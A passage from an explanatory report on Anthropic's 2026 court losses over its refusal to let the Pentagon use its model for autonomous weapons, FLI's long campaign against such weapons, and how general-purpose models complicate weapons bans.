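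Fortune's *Judge* (2026) noted that Anthropic had a second, narrower case before a federal appeals court in Washington. That is probably the case it lost four weeks later. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September that an appeals court had upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. Antipov's *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) reported that the judges were divided two to one.

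The episode gives some support to the people who warned Aguirre about antagonising the military. Anthropic objected to two uses of its model and lost its place as a supplier, and with it a chance to influence how the military uses AI. But Anthropic was refusing a customer's terms, which is a more direct challenge than signing an open letter. FLI has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015 without any comparable punishment, though it had no military contracts to lose.

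The rulings also bear out Tegmark's warning in February that company policy alone was not enough. Even Lin's decision protects only the company's right to refuse. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, one firm's refusal changes who supplies the software but perhaps not how the weapon works.

General-purpose models also make it harder to separate a weapons ban from the rest of AI. The quadcopter in the 2015 letter needed software written to find and attack people. A military contractor could instead connect a commercial model to a drone, so the same model might plan a holiday for one customer and select a target for another. Inspectors would have to examine how an army had connected and instructed the model, since the model would look the same in both uses. Such a drone would also combine autonomous AI with weapons, which Bengio had warned about in 2023.

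A company can agree with FLI about autonomous weapons and still clash with it over advanced AI. On 18 November 2026, three days before Tegmark's statement on Geneva, FLI publicised a condemnation of Anthropic by leading figures, who accused it of racing recklessly to build self-improving AI. Anthropic had accepted a limit on what its customers could do with Claude, but FLI also wanted limits on what Anthropic could build.
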